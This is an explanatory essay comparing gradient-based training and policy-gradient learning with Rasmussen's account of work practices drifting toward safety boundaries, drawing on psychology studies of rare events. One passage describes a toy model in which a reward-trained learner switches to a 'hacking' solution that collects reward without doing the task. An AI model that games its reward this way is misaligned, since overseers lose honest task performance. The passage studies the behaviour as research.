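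For language models the objective is normally the expected reward without a discount (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026), so this problem disappears. But *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes two other ways that the algorithms change the gradient. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how much one batch of data can change the probability of an action, which makes training more stable but biases the gradient when the program reuses a batch. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the division doubles the gradient from a prompt that the model gets right half the time, and multiplies it by 3.3 for one that it gets right one time in ten. The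 step over many prompts therefore no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

### Force, metric, bias and noise

A fair comparison with work needs a description that includes these departures from a bare gradient. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, supplies one. He writes the change in a learner's parameters as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

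The force, f, is typically the slope of performance. The metric, M, converts force into movement, and may allow long steps in some directions and only short ones in others. The bias, b, is any systematic change that does not come from the present force. The noise, ξ, averages to zero. Frank derives the formula from the Price equation, an identity in evolutionary biology, and says that it is not an empirical hypothesis. One could write the changes in a workplace in the same form, but that would not be evidence that work resembles training. The formula is useful for seeing which terms a theory specifies and which it leaves out.

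In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate, which is the same in every direction, and b is zero. Many optimizers add momentum, moving the parameters along a running average of past gradients. Suppose the average keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step, and the upward slope of performance changes from +1 to −1 after a long steady period. The average falls to 0.8, then to 0.62, and stays positive for six steps, during which the learner moves against the current slope. Frank counts the contribution of past gradients as bias.

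Adam, a widely used optimizer, combines momentum with a metric. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. As a result, Adam and gradient descent can move in very different directions from the same slope. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.1, gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far as the second, whereas Adam moves both by about the same amount.

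Frank's formula also applies to the average of a population, and M is then the variation among its members. Suppose half of a company's delivery robots always take the short route, earning 1.0, and half always take the long route, earning 0.6. The company renews its fleet in proportion to these earnings. Relative to the average of 0.8, the earnings are 1.25 and 0.75, so the force, which is their difference, is 0.5. If the short route counts as 1 and the long route as 0, the variance is 0.25. The change is the product of the two, 0.125, so the share of robots on the short route rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. If every robot had taken the long route, the variance would have been zero and the fleet could not have changed in this way, however well the short route paid. Crews that only copy their more successful colleagues have the same limitation, because they can migrate only in ways in which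 they already differ.

| Term | In a learner trained with Adam | In Rasmussen's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Force | The gradient from the current batch | Cost, effort and counter gradients, with directions but no sizes |
| Metric | The learning rate, adjusted for the recent size of each parameter's gradients | Not specified |
| Bias | The push from past gradients | Absent from the diagram |
| Noise | The random choice of data | "Brownian movements" of unknown size |

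Rasmussen's text gives grounds for adding a bias term, although he did not draw one. He reported that regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed rules, while technology changed much faster. A rule that reflects the conditions of ten years ago pushes people in a direction that may no longer make sense, much as momentum does. Cook and Rasmussen later distinguished organisations whose operating point moves in small steps, whether near the margin or far from it, from unstable ones whose operating point makes sudden large shifts. They also remarked that hardly anyone was studying where an operating point is or how it moves. Nobody can estimate a metric without records of those positions and movements.

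### Why a diagram without units fixes no direction

The missing metric matters because "steepest" means the greatest change for a given distance, and distance depends on the units. Suppose each minute a ferry crew saves on loading is worth £3 and each check it skips is worth £4. Saving m minutes and skipping c checks is then worth 3m + 4c pounds. Steepest ascent changes m and c in the ratio 3 to 4, so the crew skips four checks for every three minutes it saves.

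If the loading time is measured in hours instead, an hour is worth £180, and steepest ascent changes hours and checks in the ratio 180 to 4, or 10,800 minutes for every four checks. The steepest direction now consists almost entirely of saving time, even though the crew, the practices and the money are the same.

Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) call this the "unit problem" in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, where they raise it against theories in which the brain reduces some cost by gradient descent. A related difficulty arises even without units. A mountaineer can find the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map, but if the map is distorted, the same method gives a different route. Dividing each variable by its average or maximum does not solve the problem, because that choice of scale is just as arbitrary.

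Engineers determine the direction of the update by choosing the parameters and the optimizer, and a different choice would give a different direction. They can also use a less arbitrary distance, which measures how much a step changes the probabilities of the model's outputs. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains a method that uses this distance. For very small steps, the method's direction does not depend on how the programmer set up the parameters. This distance suits a comparison in which the policy is what moves, because it measures change in behaviour.

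The difficulty of changing a practice might be a natural distance for a workplace too. A rule that an inspector checks every week is presumably harder to bend than one that nobody has looked at for years. Surace and colleagues consider a similar idea for synapses, the connections between nerve cells, where raising the probability of transmitter release from 0.9 to 1.0 may take more energy than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Rasmussen's diagram has no such measure of distance, so it can't show which of several cheaper practices people will adopt first.

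Part of Rasmussen's argument holds in any units. Changing the units of an axis never reverses the sign of a slope, so the ferry crew will always save some minutes and skip some checks. If both changes reduce the safety margin, the crew moves toward the boundary. The conclusion is less secure if some savings make the work safer. Suppose that each minute saved adds one unit to the margin, because the ship can then sail more slowly, and each skipped check removes two. With time in minutes, a step of three minutes and four checks reduces the margin by five units. With time in hours, the steepest direction changes, and a step along it increases the margin. Rasmussen's arrows therefore require either a metric or the stronger assumption that every cheaper or easier practice also reduces the margin. Even that assumption is not enough if the crew cannot change one practice without changing another.

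Krasnovsky had to choose a metric for software. His projection follows a straight line in logarithms of ratios, which is a curve in ordinary percentages, so projecting along a straight line in percentages could reach a different limit first. An observer who knew what each practice saved and recorded how practices changed could in principle estimate the metric instead of choosing it, though this may take a lot of data. Surace and colleagues found that the measurements available for one model of a synapse fitted ordinary distance but were probably too few to rule out a distance based on energy.

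## Is the randomness in training Brownian?

Frank's formula requires only that the noise average to zero. Brownian motion also requires independent changes that follow a bell curve, and in the drift-diffusion equation the noise has the same strength everywhere. Researchers often treat SGD noise as if it had most of these properties, and they justify this mainly by the central limit theorem.

### From random batches to a jostled particle

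Suppose that a batch contains b examples, drawn independently from the data. Let g be the average gradient over all the data and σ the standard deviation of the individual examples' gradients. The batch gradient is an average of b random numbers, so it equals g plus a fluctuation with standard deviation σ/√b. By the central limit theorem, this fluctuation approximately follows a bell curve when b is large, even if the individual gradients do not. Park, Favoni and colleagues (2024), in *Random Matrix Theory for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore write an SGD step as

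new w = w − ηg + (ησ/√b) z

where η is the learning rate and z is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

To turn these steps into continuous motion, Ohzeki (2026), in *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics*, counts each step as η units of time. One unit of time then contains 1/η steps. Each adds noise with variance η²σ²/b, so the total is ησ²/b. The result is the Langevin model:

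dw = −g dt + √(ησ²/b) dW

This is the drift-diffusion equation with v = −g and D = ησ²/(2b), except that g changes with w. Ohzeki calls D an effective temperature because it measures how strongly the noise moves the parameters. D depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio, so doubling the learning rate should affect the noise the same way as halving the batch size. Park and colleagues tested this on a simple network for which they knew the correct answer. The learned values scattered around the correct ones, and when the team varied the learning rate and batch size separately, the width of the scatter grew with √(η/b), as predicted.

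The two-example model from the introduction gives an idea of how accurate the Langevin model is. The average loss is lowest at w = 2.8, where σ is 0.8. With one example per batch and a learning rate of 0.1, D is 0.032. The average slope changes by 2.5 per unit of w, which pulls w back toward 2.8. If the noise stays as strong as it is at 2.8, the Langevin model predicts a typical long-run distance of 0.113 from that point. The actual training steps give 0.124. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two figures are 0.0358 and 0.0361.

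The approximation is thus good when the steps are small and there are many of them. *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (2022) makes this precise. If the loss is smooth enough and its gradient does not grow too fast, then over a fixed span of training time the equation and SGD give nearly the same averages, with an error of at most a constant times η. The guarantee covers averages over many runs, not the path of any single run, which need not be Brownian. It also leaves the size of the constant unspecified. The noise shrinks along with the error, because D is itself proportional to η. If the learning rate went to zero at a fixed batch size, only plain gradient descent would remain.

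In practice the model is often accurate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compares it with the exact formula for a simple case of SGD and with simulated runs, and finds almost identical final losses. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) cites close agreement for several kinds of network, but warns that it can break down at large learning rates. Researchers still rely on the model for the end of training, when the parameters hover near a minimum. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) use it in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* to work out how much a network gains from averaging its parameters over the last part of a run.

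### A landscape that changes with every batch

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) already noted that the continuous picture fails at larger learning rates. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026), Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues propose a different picture. In the Langevin model, a particle moves over a fixed landscape, the average loss, while noise from outside the landscape shakes it. In their picture, the landscape changes with each batch because each batch has its own loss, and the optimizer takes an ordinary downhill step on that loss with no outside noise.

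In the two-example model, example A's loss is a shallow bowl with its lowest point at w = 2, and example B's is a bowl four times as steep with its lowest point at w = 3. Each step goes downhill in one of the two bowls, and the choice of bowl is the only source of randomness. The strength of the noise therefore depends on w. At w = 1 the two gradients each differ from their average by 3.5, and at w = 2.8 by 0.8. At w = 3.33 the gradients are equal, so there is no noise. A particle in a gas of uniform temperature, by contrast, is subject to noise everywhere.

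The Langevin model allows the noise strength to vary with position, since σ can depend on w. The error comes from the size of the steps. In the derivation of the time to the boundary, the average of dx² was 2D dt because noise dominates drift over a short enough time. A training step may be too large for this to hold. Its average square is η²(σ²/b + g²), and the standard Langevin model drops the g². At w = 1 in the two-example model, g² is 20.25 and σ² is 12.25, so the dropped term is larger than the one that remains.

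Ignashin and colleagues show with a one-parameter example that this can change the outcome completely. On each batch the gradient is G + Hθ, where θ is the distance from the minimum of the average loss. G is a random push with mean zero and variance d, and H is the curvature of that batch's landscape, with mean λ and variance Γ. One step of SGD is then

new θ = (1 − ηH)θ − ηG

Squaring and averaging shows that each step multiplies the mean square of θ by (1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ and then adds η²d. Suppose that λ is 1, Γ is 3.5 and η is 0.5. Three effects change the mean square:

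| Effect of one step | Formula | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the minimum | −2ηλ | −1.000 |
| Variation in curvature between batches | +η²Γ | +0.875 |
| Square of the average step | +η²λ² | +0.250 |

The Langevin model includes only the first two effects, which add up to −0.125, so it predicts that the variance settles at 2d. Adding the third effect brings the sum to +0.125, so the exact mean square grows by 12.5 per cent per step and never settles. Starting from the minimum, it reaches about 720d after 50 steps.

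This disagreement occurs only at rather special values. At a learning rate of 0.5 and a mean curvature of 1, Γ must lie between 3 and 4, which means the curvature varies wildly. If H follows a bell curve, the landscape curves downward for about 30 per cent of batches, and a step on one of them carries θ away from the minimum. An observer of a single run would not normally see growth. The average displacement halves at every step, and a typical large displacement shrinks by more than 40 per cent. The mean square grows because a few runs meet a series of extreme batches and go very far out.

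Ignashin and colleagues also repair the Langevin equation by putting the g² back into the noise term. It then predicts the correct variance and the correct condition for the variance to settle, though smaller differences remain at higher orders. The repaired equation still contains Brownian motion, so their title is stronger than this part of their result. Their calculation also assumes one Brownian property, the independence of successive batches. Most training runs lack it because they go through all the data once before repeating any, so the examples already used in a pass limit which ones can come next.

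### Steep directions and flat ones

A network's average loss curves steeply along some directions in parameter space and hardly at all along others. Ignashin and colleagues predict that, near a point where the average gradient is zero, the variance of the parameters along a steep direction rises for a while and then levels off at about ηd/(2λ), because the slope pulls the parameters back. They predict that along a nearly flat direction, where there is almost no pull, the parameters diffuse, with a variance of about η²nd after n steps.

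They also found that the noise is roughly proportional to the curvature. The ratio d/λ is therefore about the same in all steep directions, and so is the final width of the scatter. In flat directions the noise is weak and runs spread apart slowly, but there are so many of these directions that separate runs still end up noticeably far apart.

Their first test used a 386-parameter network that recognises handwritten digits. They started 1,000 runs from the same trained parameters and measured how far the runs spread in each direction. They repeated the test with a small language model that had to shift each letter of a Shakespeare text by one place in the alphabet. In both tests, most directions were nearly flat and a few were steep, and both kinds behaved as predicted over the length of the runs.

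A third test used a language model with 6.6 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. It could cover only the 20 steepest directions, so only the two small models support the finding of diffusion along flat ones. In the steep directions the variance did level off. At a learning rate of 0.001 the Langevin model and the step-by-step theory agreed to within 3 per cent. At 0.01 the Langevin model was about 23 per cent too low, while the step-by-step theory had a typical error below 10 per cent. The 23 per cent error is far milder than the runaway growth in the toy example. However, the original training had used a rate of 0.05, and at that rate the theory would give no stable variance for the measured curvatures of around 50. The theory therefore describes small movements around a trained point better than the training that led there.

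A steep direction roughly resembles a work practice that loses somebody time or money as soon as it changes, and a flat one resembles a practice that can change without anyone losing either. In the drift-diffusion equation, the flat case has no drift, and noise alone eventually carries the operating point to the boundary.

Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others is called anisotropic. The simplest gas jostles a particle equally from all sides, but Brownian motion can accommodate anisotropic noise with a separate D for each direction. Heavy tails, meaning that very large deviations are much more common than a bell curve allows, are a more serious departure. Several studies that Ignashin and colleagues review found them in batch noise. Such noise can carry a learner across a wide margin in one jump, whereas Brownian motion needs many small movements that happen to go in the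 same direction. The 23 million years in the earlier table would then be far too long. In the toy example, heavy tails can arise even if each batch's G and H follow bell curves, because repeated multiplication by 1 − ηH makes extreme values of θ common.

### Late trucks or molecules

Rasmussen compared the variability of work to the motion of molecules, but he attributed it to changing local conditions. He wrote that operators' violations of formal rules appear "quite rational, given the actual work load and timing constraints". If a crew loads in an unusual order because a truck is late, the truck's arrival is random, and the crew is doing what suits that day. The crew's choice is much more like a downhill step on one batch's loss landscape than like a blow from a molecule.

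The two explanations could be tested by measuring how much practice varies at different operating points. If the variation comes from noise of equal strength everywhere, as in a heat bath, it should be the same at every operating point. If it comes from changes in the landscape, it should be largest where different days require different ways of working, and small where every day requires the same one. In that case, a manager who wants less variation would do better to keep conditions steady, for example by giving trucks fixed arrival times, than to urge the crew to be consistent.

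The comparison has limits, because Rasmussen wanted a thermodynamic description, which does not follow each collision. Every collision in a gas also has a cause, and physicists call the result random because they choose not to track the causes. On this view, the late truck can go into the noise term just as a molecule's collisions can.

A second objection is that each SGD step changes the parameters until later steps undo it, while a crew may deal with a late truck and return to its usual order the next morning. In that case its practice has not changed, so the changing landscape fits only adjustments that affect how the crew works afterwards. Batches also come from a fixed dataset, usually in shuffled order, whereas a broken crane or a busy season affects many days in a row, and the crew's own choices can affect the next day's conditions. Finally, the label on Rasmussen's diagram attributes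 the movements to experiments, which are more like the noise a reinforcement learner creates by trying out actions.

On balance, the changing landscape is the better reading of Rasmussen's sentence about local conditions, because it preserves the cause he named. He may not have cared about the difference, since his argument for migration needs only variation that sometimes carries the operating point over the boundary, and both readings supply that. The choice matters more for calculating the time to reach the boundary, because a diffusion coefficient D that varies with position can change the result a great deal.

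### A nearly straight path

In reinforcement learning of language models, early progress helps a lot in predicting where a model ends up, whereas it would help little if noise dominated training. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied 13 models and 10 training algorithms, mostly on mathematical reasoning. A language model stores most of its parameters in tables of numbers called weight matrices. For each matrix, they subtracted the values before training from those after it, and split the difference into a sum of simple pieces, each of which adds one pattern to the matrix's output in response to one pattern in its input. They then added only the largest piece to the original model, scaled up to the size of the whole change. On average, this recovered more than 99 per cent of the trained model's reasoning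 performance.

They also followed the direction of this largest piece during training and found that it moved almost linearly as accuracy rose. On average, a linear fit accounted for 91.4% of the variation (R² = 0.914). This is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because the fit uses thousands of dimensions to match far fewer saved models, so it will find whichever direction the path happened to take. A random walk with no drift, in very many dimensions, would give an R² of about 0.99 in such a fit against the number of steps.

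Prediction is a better test, because the future steps of a driftless random walk do not depend on its past and so cannot be extrapolated from it. Cai and colleagues used the first 40 per cent of a training run to extrapolate the largest pieces. The model at that stage averaged 46.3 over six tests, the extrapolated version 53.3, and the fully trained model 53.4. With two other algorithms, extrapolation closed less of the gap, about two thirds with one and half with the other.

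Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted each weight separately against the number of training steps, without selecting a direction in weight space. More than 70 per cent of the weights had an R² above 0.7, whereas a driftless random walk averages about 0.44 in this test. The model's behaviour also changed steadily. The log-probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" rose almost linearly, while those of "earlier" and "alternatively" fell.

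The noise can be large even when the path is straight. Wang and colleagues describe the single steps as noisy, but a steady drift eventually outgrows the noise, as in the drift-diffusion equation. Much of the change in the weights also lies outside the dominant direction. In one comparison by Cai and colleagues, the largest piece was only 19.3 per cent of the size of the whole change before they scaled it up. They identified the part of the movement that improves reasoning, and the rest may include a good deal of diffusion. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) supports that interpretation. It attributes the success of a similar extrapolation to keeping only the dominant direction, which discards noise from the optimizer.

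Noise may help to make the path straight. Wang and colleagues ruled out a small learning rate and the choice of optimizer as the main cause. They then added noise to supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers and its path is normally less straight. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582, although still more noise lowered it again. Their explanation is that a noisy signal hides rare patterns, so the model learns the frequent ones, whose direction hardly changes. The increase is too small for noise to account for the whole effect. The drift-diffusion equation treats v and D as separate quantities, but if this explanation is right, they are not separate in such training, because the noise helps to determine which way the learner drifts.

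The drift can also be extrapolated only so far. When Wang and colleagues drew a line through the starting point and step 300, performance improved along it until about step 900 and then declined. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated slope, which grow with distance. An observer who knew the direction in which a crew's practice was moving would have the same problem forecasting when it would reach the safety boundary. None of these experiments includes such a boundary. They measured accuracy, mostly in mathematics and programming, so they show that a learner can move steadily in one direction for hundreds of steps, but not whether that direction is safe.

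## Do workers and learners find the gradient in the same way?

In the Langevin model, the slope of the loss sets the direction and the noise only disturbs it. Rasmussen, however, attributed the Brownian movements in his diagram to experiments, which implies that people learn which way is easier because their work varies. A crew that loaded the ship identically every day could not discover a better way to do it.

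### Calculating a direction and trying one

Supervised SGD doesn't need this kind of variation. In the model with two examples, the optimizer has the correct answers and the formula that links w to the error, so it can calculate what a change in w would do without making the change. If it uses both examples at every step, the batch noise disappears and the model still learns.

An agent that learns from reward has no such formula, because it does not know what an action would earn until it takes it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how such an agent can follow a gradient anyway. He called his family of update rules REINFORCE. The delivery robot's rule is one example, and the general form for two actions is

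change in θ = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × (y − p)

Here p is the probability of one of the two actions, and y is 1 if the agent took that action and 0 if it took the other. The baseline is a number that does not depend on the action just taken, such as the average of earlier rewards. Williams proved that the average of these updates equals the learning rate times the gradient of the expected reward, provided the environment keeps responding in the same way. The agent never calculates that gradient or stores the data needed to estimate it.

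Without variation, this learning stops. If the agent is certain to take one action, p and y are both 1, so their difference is 0 and θ does not change, whatever the reward. Williams described search as necessary to any reinforcement learning, but noted that it need not be random. For example, a crew could search systematically by trying each of four loading orders for a week.

A program training a neural network can calculate how each parameter affects the probabilities of the actions, and it needs trials only to learn how the actions affect reward. Rasmussen's workers similarly have to learn the effects of their actions by trying them. Even the cost gradient, which management supplies, usually reaches a crew as a target, such as an earlier departure, and the crew still has to find out which changes to its routine would meet it.

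Trials do not have to be deliberate. REINFORCE draws its actions at random, and this amounts to a search only because the agent makes rewarded actions more likely. If a late truck forces a crew to load in an unusual order, and that order is quicker, the crew has learned as much as if it had planned the trial. This reduces the difference between Rasmussen's two explanations of the Brownian movements, local conditions and experiments. However, a crew that uses the new order only when a truck is late cannot tell whether the order or something else about those days saved the time. An agent that draws its actions at random under the same conditions does not have this problem.

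### A shortcut that pays slightly more

Suppose that a crew can load a ship by a careful method, which earns 0.8, or by a shortcut, which earns 1.0. It takes the shortcut with a probability p that depends on a parameter θ, the shortcut's logit, through the delivery robot's formula. With the current average reward as the baseline and a learning rate of 1, the average push on θ is

0.2 × p(1 − p)

The average push is 0.0095 at p = 0.05 and 0.05 at p = 0.5. Most of the push at p = 0.05 comes from the rare occasions when the crew takes the shortcut. The average reward at that point is 0.81, so each shortcut raises θ by 0.19 × 0.95 ≈ 0.18, while each careful loading raises it by only 0.0005. The table shows the result of following the average push from several starting points.

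| Initial use of the shortcut | Push on θ per loading | Loadings until the crew uses it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.0002 | about 5,060 |
| 1 per cent | 0.002 | about 540 |
| 5 per cent | 0.0095 | about 124 |
| 20 per cent | 0.032 | about 33 |

Migration is therefore slow at first, then fast, then slow again once the careful method has become rare. The probability of the shortcut rises about 28 times as fast when it is at 50 per cent as when it is at 5 per cent. The exact timing depends on the use of a logit, and other learning rules give a different curve, but any learner that relies only on its own trials must try the shortcut at least once before it can migrate.

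The factor p(1 − p) is also the variance of the crew's choice, so the push toward the shortcut equals its advantage multiplied by the variation in behaviour, as it did for Frank's fleet of robots. In the drift-diffusion equation, reducing the noise left the push toward the boundary unchanged, but here a manager who reduces use of the shortcut from 5 to 1 per cent also weakens the push toward it and adds over 400 loadings to the time before it becomes common. The same strictness would slow the discovery of a method that was both quicker and safer.

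A crew still learning the job can also fail. Geodesic, a group that studies how a language model's starting tendencies affect its later training, analysed this case in a toy model with nearly the same numbers. Failure earns 0, an honest attempt earns 0.8 because it succeeds four times in five, and a "hacking" solution that collects the reward without doing the task earns 1. The average push on each action's logit is the action's probability times its reward minus the average reward, with the subtraction done first.

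Suppose a beginner fails 90 per cent of the time, succeeds by the careful method 9 per cent of the time and takes the shortcut 1 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.082, so the push is 0.065 on the careful method and 0.009 on the shortcut. The careful method grows much faster, although its reward is lower. In Geodesic's model, a learner with a low initial probability of hacking likewise learned the honest solution first. But once honest attempts had become the norm, only hacking could increase the reward, and with enough further training the learner switched to it. In runs that used small samples instead of the average push, some learners happened to hack early and settled on hacking, even from starting points where following the average push still led to the honest solution.

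Chance can also work against the better-rewarded action. Williams discussed a simple two-action algorithm from his family that eventually settles on one action for good. It always moves toward the better action on average, but it may still settle on the worse one. He compared this to a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers. A walker who starts three steps from each barrier and steps the right way 60 per cent of the time ends at the wrong barrier in 23 per cent of cases. With ten steps to each barrier, this falls to 1.7 per cent. Learning in smaller steps therefore makes the mistake less likely. The comparison suggests that some work crews will stay with the careful method because the shortcut did badly on the few days they tried it, and their restraint would not be evidence that they understood the danger.

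### An accident that most crews do not see

Now suppose that each use of the shortcut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that reduces the reward by 500. This lowers the shortcut's average reward by 0.5 per use, to 0.5, so the careful method is better. The true push on θ becomes −0.3 × p(1 − p), which is −0.075 at p = 0.5, so the gradient now points away from the shortcut.

A crew that uses the shortcut 200 times has an 82 per cent chance (0.999^200) of having no accident. If it has none, the shortcut has earned 1.0 every time, and the crew's experience favours using it. One accident lowers the average to −1.5, so no sample of this size can give an average close to the true 0.5. Over many crews the estimates average 0.5, as Williams's theorem requires, but about four out of five crews get the direction wrong.

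The outcome depends on how fast the crew learns compared with how often accidents happen. The next table shows how many times a crew would use the shortcut while its use rose from 5 to 95 per cent, and the chance of reaching 95 per cent without an accident.

| Learning rate | Uses of the shortcut on the way | Chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 124 | 88 per cent |
| 0.1 | about 1,240 | 29 per cent |
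| 0.01 | about 12,400 | about 1 in 250,000 |

At a learning rate of 1, the shortcut is usually an established habit before the first accident. At 0.01, by the time the average crew has used the shortcut 1,000 times, enough for one accident on average, it still uses it on fewer than one occasion in four. An accident at that point lowers its use of the shortcut to less than 1 per cent. A slow learner is therefore more likely to have an accident before the habit forms, though it also has more accidents in the process.

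The layered defences Rasmussen describes make the problem even harder, because a lapse in another department can make a harmless shortcut dangerous. Even thousands of uneventful trials would then reflect conditions that no longer hold. Williams's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that each action's rewards follow a fixed distribution.

### How people treat rare events

Psychologists have studied whether people make the same mistake. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues reported an experiment with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read a description of each gamble that listed all the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, one for each option. Each press drew an outcome from that button's option, and the students could press as often as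 they liked, for free, before choosing which option to play for money. Twenty-five students from each group answered each of the six problems. Four of the problems offered a choice between a gamble and a certain outcome.

| Gamble | Certain alternative | Chose the gamble after a description | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36 per cent | 88 per cent |
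| 10 per cent chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 10 per cent chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 80 per cent chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72 per cent | 44 per cent |

The third gamble is the closest to the shortcut, because it avoids a small certain loss but risks a large one. Students who had sampled the outcomes took that risk twice as often as students who knew the odds, although the gamble was slightly worse on average. In all six problems, the students who had sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less than the other group did, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

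Small samples account for much of this. The median student drew 15 times per problem, about seven times from each option. Across the problems, 78 per cent met the rare event less often than its probability implied. All 12 students who met the loss of 32 less often than expected chose to gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who met it at least as often as expected. These numbers are small, but the difference is large. Someone who drew seven times would miss a 1 in 1,000 accident more than 99 per cent of the time, so sampling alone should produce an even stronger effect at such odds.

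Recent outcomes also seem to have counted for more in the students' choices. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into halves and predicted the choice separately from the average winnings in each half. Predictions from the earlier half were correct for 59 per cent of choices, compared with 75 per cent for the later half. REINFORCE can have a similar bias if its baseline is a running average of rewards, a common option that Williams described. If each new reward contributes a tenth of the average, the last seven rewards make up just over half of it.

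Sampling was free in this experiment, whereas at work every trial has consequences. Hertwig and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev in which people chose repeatedly and learned the result of each choice, as a worker or a REINFORCE agent does. Offered an 80 per cent chance of 4 or a certain 3, 63 per cent took the gamble, compared with 20 per cent in a well-known study that described the odds. Across the six problems, choices in the two experiments on experience were very similar, with a correlation of 0.93.

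Psychologists disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) report that Fox and Hadar attribute the gap between description and experience to sampling error. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error doesn't explain all of the underweighting. If Fox and Hadar are right, people respond sensibly to what they have seen, and the comparison with a policy-gradient learner is close. If people also discount accidents they have seen, workers are more prone to migrate than such a learner would be.

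The average may also hide differences between people. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, note that studies of overall choice rates support the idea that people rely on small samples, whereas studies of individual choices suggest that a sizeable minority focuses strongly on the short term. A safety manager would want to know which is true, because a minority who ignore rare accidents need a different response from a whole workforce that has never seen one.

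### Safety devices in daily use

One example from outside the laboratory comes from Israel, where most buyers of new cars in the late 1990s paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which made it less attractive to thieves. After only two weeks, most of them had stopped detaching the panel (Yechiam, Erev and Barron, 2006, cited in Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021, *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*).

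The buyers had evidently thought theft likely enough to pay for protection. But buying the radio was a single decision about a known danger, whereas detaching the panel was a small nuisance every time they parked. If the chance of theft was, say, 1 in 1,000 each time, a driver who parked 40 times in two weeks and left the panel in place would have had a 96 per cent chance of seeing no harm. The drivers may also have found the panel more of a nuisance than they expected, so the finding does not isolate the effect of rare events. It still resembles what Rasmussen described, because people dropped a precaution that took effort and saw no consequence.

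Plonsky and colleagues also cite research showing that workers often fail to use protective gear when supervisors do not enforce it, even if they overestimate the risk. This counts against the view that people take risks because they underestimate them. A worker may describe the danger accurately, or overstate it, and still follow a habit reinforced by days without an accident.

In their own experiments, Plonsky and colleagues gave people complete information and also let them learn from repeated play. Groups of four played a game in which the reckless option paid 1 point 98 per cent of the time and lost 60 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.22. The responsible option paid 0 unless somebody was reckless, in which case it carried a 2 per cent chance of losing 60 points. Players chose the reckless option 91 per cent of the time.

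That figure overstates the neglect of rare events. Once one player is reckless, the responsible option loses 1.2 points on average, so recklessness becomes the better choice for everyone else. The rules resemble Rasmussen's layered defences in this respect.

A second version of the game gives clearer evidence. It added an option, modelled on a health app, that usually paid 2 points but had a 10 per cent chance of losing 19. Whatever the other players did, this option was riskier than the responsible one and worse on average. But it did better most of the time, and players made it 62 per cent of their choices, while reckless choices fell to 16 per cent. They had read all the probabilities in the instructions, so ignorance cannot explain the result.

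Plonsky and colleagues then tried the idea in a nursing home during the COVID-19 pandemic. Employees' use of a contact-tracing app more than tripled when the app also began to save them a little time each day, and it stayed high for at least four weeks. The employees followed a small, frequent benefit, which in this case led them toward the safer practice. Taxing reckless choices is less straightforward. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, offered people three options, two of them risky, and taxed the more attractive risky one. Some taxation made people safer, but too much made them less safe, possibly because a high tax drives people to the other risky option. Following a gradient would also lead them there if that option still paid better most of the time.

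### After a bad experience

Experience can also make learners too cautious. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) traced this caution to people and organisations repeating what has worked and avoiding what has not. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones as well.

Suppose a new loading method earns 1.2 on half of all days and 0.6 on the rest. Its average of 0.9 beats the careful method's 0.8. If every crew tries it for one day and drops it if that day is bad, half will give up a better method for good. Crews that start with a good day keep using it and learn its true average. Learners therefore correct estimates that are too high but not those that are too low. Denrell and March found that this creates a bias against risky and novel alternatives.

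Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the argument to learners who choose a disappointing option less often without abandoning it. REINFORCE with two actions learns in this way. In the first example, without accidents, a crew whose use of the shortcut falls from 5 to 1 per cent through bad luck needs over 400 more loadings to return to 5 per cent, because it now rarely tries the shortcut. An accident has a far larger effect. If a crew with a learning rate of 1 uses the shortcut 95 per cent of the time and then has the accident that costs 500, a single update lowers its probability of using the shortcut to about one in four billion.

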